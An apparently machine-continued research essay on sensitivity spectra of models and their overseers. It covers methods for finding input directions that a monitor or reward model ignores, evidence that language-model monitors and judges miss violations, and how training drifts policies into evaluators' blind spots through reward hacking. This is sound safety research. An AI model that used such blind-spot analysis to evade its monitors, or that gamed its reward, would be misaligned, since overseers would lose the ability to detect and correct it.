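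A developer who suspects that a model's sensitivities change under some condition can measure them on inputs that meet it. For example, a team testing a monitor for dangerous requests could compute its AGOP separately for messages in other languages, messages that contain code and messages that claim to come from an administrator. If a direction is null in ordinary messages but stiff in one of these groups, the monitor's sensitivity to it depends on the type of message. This method can only find conditions that someone thinks to test.

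### A long step along many sloppy directions

An input has so many sloppy directions that a step could be very long and still have a tiny predicted effect. For the first token of a reply, a nine-token message to GPT-2 small has at least 6,144 null directions, but these may not be null for the whole reply. Suppose that each then has an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶, and that someone takes a step of length 1 along every one of them. The directions are perpendicular, so the combined step has a length of √6,144, or about 78. The quadratic formula predicts a divergence of

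D ≈ ½ × 6,144 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.003 nats,

where a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. Someone comparing replies to the two inputs would need on the order of 300 of them to notice a difference this small.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula cannot be trusted for a step of length 78. In Cavanagh and colleagues' data for GPT-2 small, the median distance between two versions of a message was 3.95, about a twentieth of that length, and sensitivity had already risen about fourfold by the middle of the path. Moving all nine tokens by 3.95 each would give a combined length of only about 12. A step of 78 therefore probably ends far from any real message, where nobody has measured the model's sensitivity.

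*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives the formula with an error term that grows with the cube of the step length. For a length of 78, the cube is about 480,000. An error of only a millionth of that would be 0.48 nats, more than 150 times the predicted 0.003 nats. The error would have to be less than about six billionths of the cube to stay below the prediction, and whether it is that small cannot be determined from the eigenvalues at the starting point.

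The formula also adds up the effects of the 6,144 directions as if they were independent. Any of the nearly 19 million pairs of directions could interact as a and b do in the product function, having no effect separately but a large effect together. The prediction could also be too high, because if the output changes slightly and then levels off, the true divergence may be even smaller than 0.003 nats.

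Some long paths have almost no effect on the model's output, such as the one that gradually turned a photograph of a goose into one of a terrier. But the researchers found these paths by recomputing the gradient at every step, not by extrapolating from the first photograph.

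## Adversaries and the gap between what a model and its overseer notice

A change that an overseer misses matters only if something else responds to it. Testing the third claim therefore requires two sensitivity matrices computed at the same input and read point, A for the model whose behavior matters and B for its overseer.

### Four cases

A direction can be stiff for both the model and the overseer, sloppy for both, or stiff for one and sloppy for the other. In this table, the model is an image classifier and the overseer is a person looking at the images.

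| | Overseer stiff | Overseer sloppy |
|---|---|---|
| **Model stiff** | Both respond, as when a cat replaces a dog in the picture. | Ordinary adversarial example: a faint pattern makes the classifier call a deer a frog, and the person sees only a deer. |
| **Model sloppy** | Invariance-based adversarial example: someone redraws a 3 as a 5, and the classifier still calls it a 3. | Neither responds, as when one pixel gets slightly brighter. |

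Invariance-based examples exploit the excessive invariance described earlier. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a linear classifier to explain why they are independent of ordinary adversarial examples. The classifier's largest singular value limits how much a small input change can alter its output. Its smallest singular value and null directions determine which changes it ignores, and the largest and smallest singular values don't determine each other. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every image the same label resists all ordinary attacks but also misses any change of content.

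A nearly perfect classifier can have both weaknesses. Jacobsen and colleagues considered a classifier that had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, using only 490 of the coordinates. It got almost every ordinary test point right. Yet an attacker could slide a point around the outer sphere until the classifier placed it on the inner one, or move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. The first attack fails on points that start on the inner sphere, and the second fails on points that start on the outer sphere, so a tester who tried only one attack would have thought one sphere was safe.

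The roles change when the classifier is the overseer, for example when it screens uploaded pictures for banned content. B is then the classifier's matrix, and A describes how a careful person's judgment of the content changes. A picture whose content changes while the classifier's answer stays the same now belongs in the top right cell. That cell is the dangerous one in both arrangements, because something important changes and the overseer does not respond.

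An auditor also has to decide which changes in behavior count. Under the Fisher metric, a model that switches its greeting from "Hello" to "Hi" has changed a lot. For a safety audit, the output metric in A should give most of its weight to changes that could cause harm.

### The generalized eigenproblem as an audit

One can compare the two matrices by solving the generalized eigenproblem Av = μBv. For each solution v, μ = vᵀAv / vᵀBv is the model's squared response divided by the overseer's. The direction with the largest μ is the one in which the model responds most relative to the overseer.

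Suppose A = diag(4, 1, 0.01) and B = diag(4, 0.01, 0.0001), so the solutions are the coordinate directions x, y and z. The overseer notices a step v when vᵀBv exceeds 0.01, and the adversary cannot take a step longer than 1.

| Direction | Model (A) | Overseer (B) | Ratio μ | Longest unnoticed step | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| y | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
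| z | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

The dangerous direction is y, although x is the model's stiffest direction and z is the overseer's sloppiest. The overseer notices even a very small step along x, and the model hardly responds to a step along z. The largest unnoticed step along y affects the model 100 times as much as the largest unnoticed step along x or z, and no mixture of the three directions has a larger effect without being noticed.

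The ratio μ is the same for y and z because it does not include the limit on step length. Without that limit, the adversary could take a step of length 10 along z before the overseer noticed, and the effect would again be 1. Solving Av = μ(B/0.01 + I)v, where I is the identity matrix, includes both limits. The ratio is then about 0.5 for y and 0.01 for x and z.

The largest of these ratios also gives lower and upper bounds on the worst unnoticed effect. A step that satisfies vᵀ(B/0.01 + I)v ≤ 1 stays within both limits, so an effect of 0.5 is achievable. For any step within both limits, the same expression is at most 2, so no effect can exceed 1.

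Adding the identity matrix also solves a problem with overseers that output a single score. For these, vᵀBv is zero in all but one direction, so the original ratio μ is infinite in any of these null directions to which the model responds. Zhou, Chun and colleagues, in *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, instead search only within one observer's null directions and choose the one to which the other observer is most sensitive.

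As with a single spectrum, averaging the matrices over inputs before comparing them can mislead. If the model responds to a direction at half of all inputs and the overseer responds only at the other half, the averages show equal sensitivity, even though the overseer misses every change the model responds to.

If the overseer is a person, nobody can compute B, and measuring all of it would take far too long. Zhou and colleagues estimate the time for a 100 by 100 pixel image, assuming that only 30 directions affect what a person sees. Recovering the matrix would take on the order of 10,000 × 30 = 300,000 threshold measurements. At two minutes each, that is about 10,000 hours per person.

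As a shortcut, they compute the two image changes on which two models of human vision disagree most, then ask a person which change is easier to see. The answer favors one of the models, and a single trial can be enough to choose between them. They used such comparisons to combine two models of color vision, and the combined model was better than either original at predicting how well people tell colors apart.

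### Principal distortions

Principal distortions extend this comparison to any number of models. In *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) compute the ratio of each model's sensitivity to one image change, u, to its sensitivity to another, v. They choose the u and v for which the logarithm of this ratio varies most across the models. A model that is more sensitive to everything doesn't stand out, because its overall sensitivity cancels in the ratio.

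Given two models, the method finds the generalized eigenvectors with the largest and smallest μ. If one model oversees the other, this single calculation gives the most extreme candidate for each of the table's two mismatched cells.

The team first tried the method on four related models of early human vision. Two random distortions gave nearly the same ratio in all four models, while the principal distortions gave different ratios. Random tests could likewise make two overseers look interchangeable when they are not. The team then compared networks trained to recognize objects, using 100 photographs for most comparisons and 72 for the last one in the table.

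| Networks | What the distortions separate | Difference in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and ResNet-50 | The two architectures | AlexNet responds more to changes in detailed areas, ResNet-50 to changes in smooth areas |
| The same, plus versions trained on images with altered textures | The two architectures | Much the same as above |
| The same, plus adversarially trained versions | The two kinds of training | Ordinary networks respond more to noise, adversarially trained ones to smooth color changes and shading around edges |
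| EfficientNet and a vision transformer | The two architectures | The transformer responds more to a grid that matches the patches it divides images into |

The difference between AlexNet and ResNet-50 was the same when the team trained three copies of each from different random starting weights. Strengthening a distortion also tended to change the label given by the more sensitive network but not the other's.

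Training a second monitor on new data may therefore not give it different blind spots from the first. Training on altered textures influenced these networks' local sensitivities less than architecture did, while adversarial training influenced them more.

Feather and colleagues' method finds where models disagree but doesn't show whether the disagreement matters. They did not test people, and their calculation is guaranteed only for extremely small changes to the input. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) avoid that restriction by comparing vision models on whole images on which their predictions conflict.

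### Changing one concept with the fewest side effects

Steering is a related problem with a benign purpose. A developer may want to change one aspect of a language model's output, such as a verb's ending, and leave the rest alone. The best step has a large effect on that aspect and a small effect on everything else.

Wang and colleagues derive this step from the sensitivity matrix G of the model's next-token probabilities. Let q be the gradient of a score for the concept with respect to the activations. They look for the step δ that raises the score by a chosen amount ρ, so that q·δ = ρ, while minimizing the predicted divergence ½δᵀGδ. If G has no null directions, the answer is

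δ = ρG⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q).

This is the generalized eigenproblem again, with A = qqᵀ for the concept and B = G for the whole output. The total change in the output includes the intended change, whose size is fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues prove that minimizing the total change therefore also minimizes the side effects, under a condition on how the concept combines with the rest of the prediction.

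For example, let q = (1, 1), G = diag(4, 0.01) and ρ = 1. A step straight along q is (0.5, 0.5), with a predicted divergence of 0.50. The formula gives the step (0.0025, 0.9975), with a predicted divergence of 0.005. Both steps change the concept by the same amount, but the second is almost entirely along the sloppy direction, so its predicted divergence is about 100 times smaller.

The measured gains were much smaller. Wang and colleagues steered each model until the probability of the new verb form, relative to the old one, reached 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens had changed. The table gives the median side effect of other methods divided by that of the new one, so a value above 1 means the new method had a smaller side effect. The figures for the two larger models cover only their early and middle layers.

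| Compared with | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five published steering methods, range of medians | 1.4–6.5 | 2.2–3.5 | 1.8–3.6 |
| The same procedure with every direction treated as equally sensitive | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| The best of the other methods, chosen separately for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The middle row isolates the benefit of knowing the sensitivities. That benefit was no longer statistically significant at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models. The experiments covered only three verb endings, and each comparison included only cases where both methods reached the target.

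In principle, the gain over a straight step could approach a quarter of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For GPT-2 small, that limit is more than ten million, but the measured gain is 1.30. A large gain requires q to have sizable components along both stiff and sloppy directions. If q lies along a single eigenvector, the straight step is already the best. The procedure also limits the influence of the smallest eigenvalues, because dividing by them makes the solution unstable. A wide spectrum is therefore a poor guide to how easily anyone can make a particular change.

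The calculated direction was more accurate than the predicted size of the effect. In a small artificial model where Wang and colleagues could find the best step exactly, the typical step was 82 to 1,183 times as long as the range in which the quadratic formula is guaranteed to be accurate, but the median cosine between the calculated and exact directions was still at least 0.997 (1 means identical).

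### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

Developers can defend a classifier against ordinary adversarial examples by training it to ignore small changes. If some of those small changes alter what the image shows, the classifier learns to ignore them too.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For each of 100 digits, a program searched the training images for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then altered the original to look more like that picture, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. For 37% of the program's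 images and 88% of the handmade ones, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

The team gave the altered images to a classifier that provably labels 87% of the test images correctly under any pixel changes within the same limit of 0.4. It kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, but it agreed with people on only 60% of them, according to the paper's introduction (the results section gives 63%), and on 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee held mathematically, but it required the classifier to keep its answer even after the digit had changed.

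Other robust classifiers did no better. On the program's images that changed people's answers, an ordinary network gave people's new answer 51% of the time, while five robust ones did so 8% to 27% of the time. Developers had designed some of the five to resist only smaller changes or changes of another kind. But even training against changes below 0.1 made a network more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than an ordinary network was.

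Tramèr and colleagues trace the trade-off to the way the defense measures distance. Suppose the nearest image of a different digit is at distance 5 from the original, and another image of the same digit is at distance 8. A classifier that resists changes up to 4 may still get the image at distance 8 wrong. Extending the radius to 8 would fix that error, but the classifier would then give the different digit at distance 5 the original's label, and no other radius avoids both errors.

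A better measure of distance would help, but finding one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as finding a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labeled neighbor. An audit that measures input steps by perceptual distance is therefore limited by the accuracy of its model of perception.

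Standard tests missed the problem because MNIST contains only clean, centered digits. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, even after large changes to the pixels, but people do not recognize an 8 this way. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by also rotating and shifting the training images, but networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

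The same problem affects counts of ordinary adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier for CIFAR-10's small color photographs. It correctly labeled 73.71% of test images after an attack that could change each color value by up to 8 out of 255. The team showed the 2,629 images that fooled it to three people and to GPT-4, and judged 727 invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labeled object. In 39% of the invalid images, the classifier and most of the people chose the same wrong label. These images belong in the top left cell of the table, since the person and the classifier both responded to the change.

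Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would get about 90% of the attacked images right, which matches their predicted ceiling for classifiers with unlimited computing power and training data. The human figure is rough because it comes from three people, all members of the research team. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) reports that their classifier still ranked first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

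Text classifiers show the trade-off too. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. A synonym attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer while preserving the meaning. An antonym attack succeeds if the answer stays the same even though the meaning has changed, as when "employee" replaces "employers" in a sentence about who is driving.

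| Model | Training | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 37% | 57% | 84.0% |
| BERT | Against synonym attacks | 11% | 63% | 83.8% |
| BERT | Against both | 26% | 34% | 84.7% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 31% | 56% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa | Against synonym attacks | 10% | 67% | 86.2% |
| RoBERTa | Against both | 28% | 33% | 87.4% |

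Training against both attacks keeps a sentence's internal representation close to that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. Both models did better on both tests than after ordinary training, so the trade-off is not absolute. But synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as after training against synonyms alone. The antonym figures are somewhat too high, because swapping in an antonym does not always change the right answer.

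### Adding overseers

A second overseer helps if it responds to directions that the first does not. In the example with directions x, y and z, suppose the second overseer has the same threshold as the first and the matrix diag(0.01, 4, 0.0001), so y is its stiffest direction. The worst effect that neither overseer notices then falls from 1 to about 0.022. If both overseers had the same matrix, the worst effect would still be 1.

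With two different overseers, the worst step combines all three directions. No step along a single direction can have an unnoticed effect above 0.01, so an auditor who checked the directions one at a time would underestimate the largest unnoticed effect by half.

An overseer with one score can cover only one direction at a given input. With ten such overseers, at least one combination of the model's eleven stiffest directions is null for all ten. The model's squared response to a unit step along that combination is at least its eleventh-largest eigenvalue, so ten scores can't reduce the worst unnoticed effect of a small step below the level set by that eigenvalue.

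The number of overseers a model needs therefore depends partly on its spectrum. Under the power laws that roughly fit the top of GPT-2 small's spectrum, the eleventh eigenvalue is about 3% of the largest at layer 3 and 9% at layer 11. Ten ideal scores would remove most of the danger, but only if they tracked the model's ten stiffest directions, which change with the input.

Real overseers may also share blind spots. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that every image generator it compared failed to reproduce plain white areas on documents, while only one, Kandinsky, left out pans. Comparing the generators would have revealed the missing pans but not the problem with documents.

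Making a single overseer more sensitive also has limits. Language-model monitors have blind spots too, and an adversary who finds one may be able to evade the monitor. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) calculates the maximum accuracy of any monitor that reads only one transcript of an AI system's work. If accuracy on transcripts with and without a violation counts equally, the maximum is ½ + ½T, where T is the total variation distance between the two kinds of transcript. T is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. At T = 0, even a perfect monitor can only guess, because the transcript contains no evidence of whether a violation occurred.

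Xu's tests asked monitors whether an assistant had revealed another customer's data. With T = 1, a 20-line program was right every time, while nine language models averaged 60.9%, so missing evidence was not the main problem. In a follow-up test, telling the models what to look for raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Some of an overseer's insensitivity may therefore be easy to fix once its developers know about it.

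But a monitor that responds to every change isn't useful. When Xu asked monitors to compare two runs of the same request and report any difference, the monitors flagged 75.7% of the harmless cases, because an assistant's wording varies from run to run. An overseer needs to be sloppy in the directions that don't matter, and its developers have to decide which directions those are.

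## Optimizers and the qualities a reward model does not measure

Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a model, called the policy, so that its answers get higher scores from an overseer, which may be a reward model or a language-model judge. The third claim is that training can also move the policy far along directions the overseer ignores, even though it doesn't search for blind spots on purpose as an adversary does. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes further and argues that optimization "systematically forces the policy into the null space of the proxy evaluator."

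### The zero-gradient objection

A training step that optimizes only the score follows the score's gradient. Null directions are perpendicular to that gradient, so the step has no component along them. It has only a small component along sloppy directions. For example, if the score is x + 0.001y, a gradient step moves y a thousandth as far as x.

The same applies to search. If someone samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, any quality unrelated to the score among those answers stays the same on average.

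A reward model that is insensitive to most changes in its input may be poor at training a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training raises the reward slowly when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy produces.

The objection is correct, but it applies only to the effect of the score. Noise, a second objective or a shared budget can each move a policy along a direction that does not affect the score.

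### Noise

Each training step uses a limited sample of answers, so its update contains some random error. Later steps correct the error along stiff directions, where it changes the score, but errors along null directions go uncorrected and add up as a random walk. If each of 10,000 steps moves an ignored quality by 0.01 in a random direction, the quality typically ends up about 1 away from where it started.

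*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studies a case where the reward is completely flat across correct methods. Developers often train models on math problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is equally likely to use either of two correct methods, and a batch contains eight correct answers. The chance of an even split is 27%, so most batches favor one method. As long as the batch also contains wrong answers, training reinforces each correct method in proportion to how often it appears, so the favored method's lead grows in the next batch.

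Lochab and colleagues trained a small artificial model that started with equal probabilities, and found that it settled on one correct answer, chosen by chance. Noise made one answer more likely than the others, and the update rule amplified the difference. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) derives a similar drift along the set of correct solutions, with random fluctuations that shrink with the square root of the batch size, so four times as many samples would halve them.

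Random rewards are an extreme case, since on average they favor no direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts an experiment in which training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard math test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains did not carry over to the Llama and OLMo2 models and largely vanished on another math test. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Another, which *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines, is that the usual cap on each update lets likely words gain more probability than unlikely ones. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a training method can evidently change a model in ways the reward did not favor.

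Noise alone is unlikely to produce one particular dangerous behavior, because it favors no direction. It is more likely to erode a quality that training does not maintain.

### A second objective

The score does not change along a null direction, so even a weak influence from another source can determine where the policy ends up. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives two examples from training a simulated humanoid robot.

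In the first, the robot earned a reward for matching a commanded speed. When the command was to stand still, the reward for moving at speed v was exp(−v²/0.25). This curve is flat at v = 0, so the robot still got 85% of the maximum reward at 0.2 meters per second. It crept forward every time it was supposed to stand still, and Bora suggests that stepping slightly forward made it easier to balance. Bora then added a penalty proportional to the robot's speed, which cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 meters per second.

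In the second case, the reward had no term for how far the robot twisted its waist. The waist turned to its limit of 45 degrees and stayed there. This robot had a higher average reward than a corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%), so anyone who looked only at these numbers would have preferred it. Bora explains that if other parts of the objective slightly favor one direction, an unconstrained joint keeps moving that way until it reaches its limit.

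The same could happen to a coding assistant. Suppose its reward model does not measure whether a program handles errors, and the developers add a small penalty for long answers. Error handling takes extra lines, so leaving it out reduces the penalty without lowering the reward model's score.

A second objective can also prevent drift. Developers often penalize a policy for departing from the original model, which pulls it back along directions that don't affect the reward.

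### A shared budget

The strongest reason to expect harmful drift is that improving a measured quality often takes resources away from unmeasured ones. Suppose an answer has two qualities, a and b, and its true value is √a + √b. The score measures only a, and the total effort spent on the two qualities is fixed, so a + b = 10.

| a (the score) | b under the budget | True value under the budget | True value if b stays at 5 |
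|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 5.06 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 5.40 |

Moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0) doubles the score but lowers the true value from 4.47 to 3.16. Taking the last unit of effort from b lowers the true value more than taking the first four combined. Without the budget, raising a would not reduce b, so it would improve the answer.

This is consistent with the zero-gradient objection. Changing b alone is still a null direction, but once the budget is used up, raising a requires lowering b by the same amount. That combined step is not null, because it raises the score.

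Optimizing a score can lower a quality it does not measure even without a limit on effort. One parameter of a policy can affect several qualities. If the parameter that makes answers more detailed also makes them less accurate, training on a score that rewards detail but does not measure accuracy will lower accuracy. Search has the same effect when the score and the unmeasured quality are negatively correlated. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5, keeping the best-scoring of 100 answers lowers that quality by about 1.25 standard deviations on average.

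Economists have long studied this problem in employment contracts, where workers neglect tasks that their pay does not reflect. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the analysis to AI. In their model, a policy follows a weighted mix of the score and its designer's real goals. In the example above, equal weights lead the policy to (8, 2), while putting 90% of the weight on the score leads it to about (9.9, 0.1), where the true value is 3.46.

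Wang and Huang prove that a policy with a limited budget puts too little effort into the qualities its score doesn't measure. They also propose estimating this distortion in advance by comparing how much the reward model responds to each quality with how much the designer values it. However, their model assumes that effort spent on one quality doesn't improve any other, which is often false. For example, looking up a source can make an answer both more complete and more accurate. The estimate also requires a list of the qualities that matter, so it can't reveal one that nobody thought of.

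### How bad the neglect can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved two general theorems about shared budgets. Their model makes five assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and true value rises continuously with each.
- The score depends on only some of these attributes and rises continuously with each of those.
- All the attributes share a resource limit, and raising any of them uses up more of the resource.
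- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The optimizer eventually brings the score to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit.

By the first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimizer could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise the score. The true value can still rise overall. In the example above, it rises from 2 to 3.16 when the optimizer moves from (1, 1), where most of the budget is unused, to (10, 0).

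The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of true value, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, along with some further technical conditions, are enough to ensure this. Optimization will then reduce true value to any given level, however low, if some neglected attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete score.

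The square-root example illustrates the first theorem but not the unlimited loss, because b can't fall below zero. Many qualities of a single answer have a similar floor. For example, an answer can't be less accurate than completely wrong, but the consequences of acting on it may have a much lower floor.

The fifth assumption is the least realistic for current training, because developers can stop early or change the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can help. At (2, 8), an extra unit of effort is worth more on a than on b, so rewarding a alone improves the answer until both reach 5, and stopping there gives the best possible result. They also show that if the optimizer cannot change the unmeasured attributes, a suitable score rises only when true value does.

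### What reward models and judges fail to respond to

The budget argument applies only if real overseers ignore qualities that matter. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that score solutions to math problems. Deleting the question changed the scores less than deleting half the solution. Without a reward model, a 7-billion-parameter math model averaged 64.4% on four tests. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions raised this to 66.5%, or to 66.1% when the reward model was not given the question.

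This is less alarming than it sounds, since a solution usually reveals the question. The reward models' scores also changed a lot when the researchers changed the numbers in the question. But pairing a solution with a different question changed the scores only moderately, which is more worrying. A reward model whose scores depend little on the question could give a high score to a correct solution to the wrong problem.

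Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found that whether a judge notices an outdated citation depends on what else it sees. They asked four language models whether answers about internet standards cited a document that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some tests they also saw a line from a record of replacements, from which the researchers had removed half the entries. Where an entry was missing, the record listed the outdated document as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 such outdated citations each judge caught.

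| Judge | Documents only | Documents and faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Both columns used the same documents, so the record made the judges less sensitive to evidence they could otherwise use. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches the first three had lost, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that were still valid.

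A judge has some blind spots because it never receives the information it needs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges without access to the source document had a balanced accuracy of at most 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Judges with access scored at least 77.5%. A judge may also share blind spots with the policy. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge can miss the same medical errors that GPT models tend to make.

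These experiments show what overseers miss, but none of them trained a policy against the overseer to see whether it drifted into the gap.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a policy optimizes a learned reward model for too long. The learned model's score keeps rising, while a separate "gold" score peaks and then falls. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the gold score came from another reward model, used in place of people.

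The pattern persists in more recent systems. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. They used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only to measure progress. On a separate medical test, the score given by the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step reduced the decline but did not stop it.

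In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied failures in similar training. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, were unanimously rejected by three stronger judges. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

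In many of the errors, the judge gave credit even though the answer was missing something the criterion required. In 33% of cases, the criterion had several required parts and the answer did not include all of them. In another 21%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim.

The second problem was that the rubrics left out important qualities, which a better judge did not fix. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. Completeness had improved, but factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. This is the closest match to the budget example. Adding material satisfies more criteria, but it also makes an answer longer and introduces more claims that could be wrong. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the judges of overall quality were language models.

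Over-optimization is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. Optimizing it does no harm because it ranks every answer correctly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that the damage from over-optimization comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. In its analysis, a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly can produce nearly optimal results under moderate optimization.

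### Insensitivity and oversensitivity

A gold score can fall because the policy drifted along sloppy directions or because the reward model responds too strongly to something unimportant, so the fall alone does not show which happened.

| Failure | What changes in the answer | Effect on the score | Effect on true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity | It omits a required warning | Little or none | Falls |
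| Oversensitivity | It adds unnecessary length | Rises | Stays the same or falls |

Only insensitivity supports the third claim. In the second case, the gradient points directly toward the mistake, so the policy moves along a stiff direction and no drift is needed.

Many well-known examples of reward hacking are of this second kind. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds known biases into a judge to study how policies exploit them.

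The two failures can also occur together. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training made a legal model's answers 86 words longer on average and added citations and legal jargon, while accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The added jargon suggests that the reward was oversensitive to style. But the reward was also nearly uncorrelated with accuracy during training, so it did little to prevent the decline. To separate the causes, researchers would need to retrain the model with length and style held fixed. If accuracy still fell, oversensitivity to those features could not fully explain the decline.

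Yang and colleagues' results are ambiguous for the same reason. Their policy's quality may have fallen because the judge was insensitive to it, because the judge scored a certain style too highly, or both. Mahmoud and colleagues' catalog of missing parts and claims is better evidence of insensitivity.

### Tracking drift along a measured spectrum

No published study appears to have measured a reward model's input spectrum and then tracked a policy's drift along it. The closest is *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025), which trained a fast image generator to imitate a slower one. The reward was the similarity between the two generators' images, as measured by pretrained image encoders. The paper proves that, to first order, any change that is null for all the encoders leaves this reward unchanged.

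When Tighkhorshid and colleagues continued one run well past its planned length, the images developed visible artifacts that the reward did not penalize. They attribute this to drift along the encoders' null directions. That is plausible, particularly since this run had no penalty for departing from the original generator, but they did not compute the null directions for these images or measure movement along them. If the artifacts slightly raised the similarity score, they could also come from oversensitivity.

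They suggest that combining encoders helps because fewer directions are null for all of them. The four-encoder reward gave the best average image quality, but on one of the two datasets its lead over a single encoder was much smaller than the variation between runs. Some combinations were worse than one encoder alone.

An experiment on a language model could test the claim directly.

1. Choose a layer in the middle of the reward model. According to *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026), most training systems use a single score computed from the final activations. If that last step is linear, its gradient is the same for every answer, so even the AGOP has only one active direction there. The special representation in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) would also be a poor choice, because its training filters out details that don't affect preferences,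 which may be where the drift occurs.

2. Compute the AGOP of the score, and its spectrum, with respect to a shift applied equally to all of an answer's tokens. Use thousands of answers from the untrained policy, including many high-scoring ones, since errors there matter most.

3. Train the policy and save copies along the way. Have each copy answer the same prompts, pass the answers through the unchanged reward model, and record how far the average activations have moved along each direction. Measure the movement in standard deviations of the original answers, so that directions with more natural variation don't appear to drift more.

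4. Repeat the training with different random seeds, batch sizes and length limits, and with and without a second objective. Noise should send different runs in different directions and have less effect with larger batches. A shared budget should push them the same way, and more strongly when the length limit is tight.

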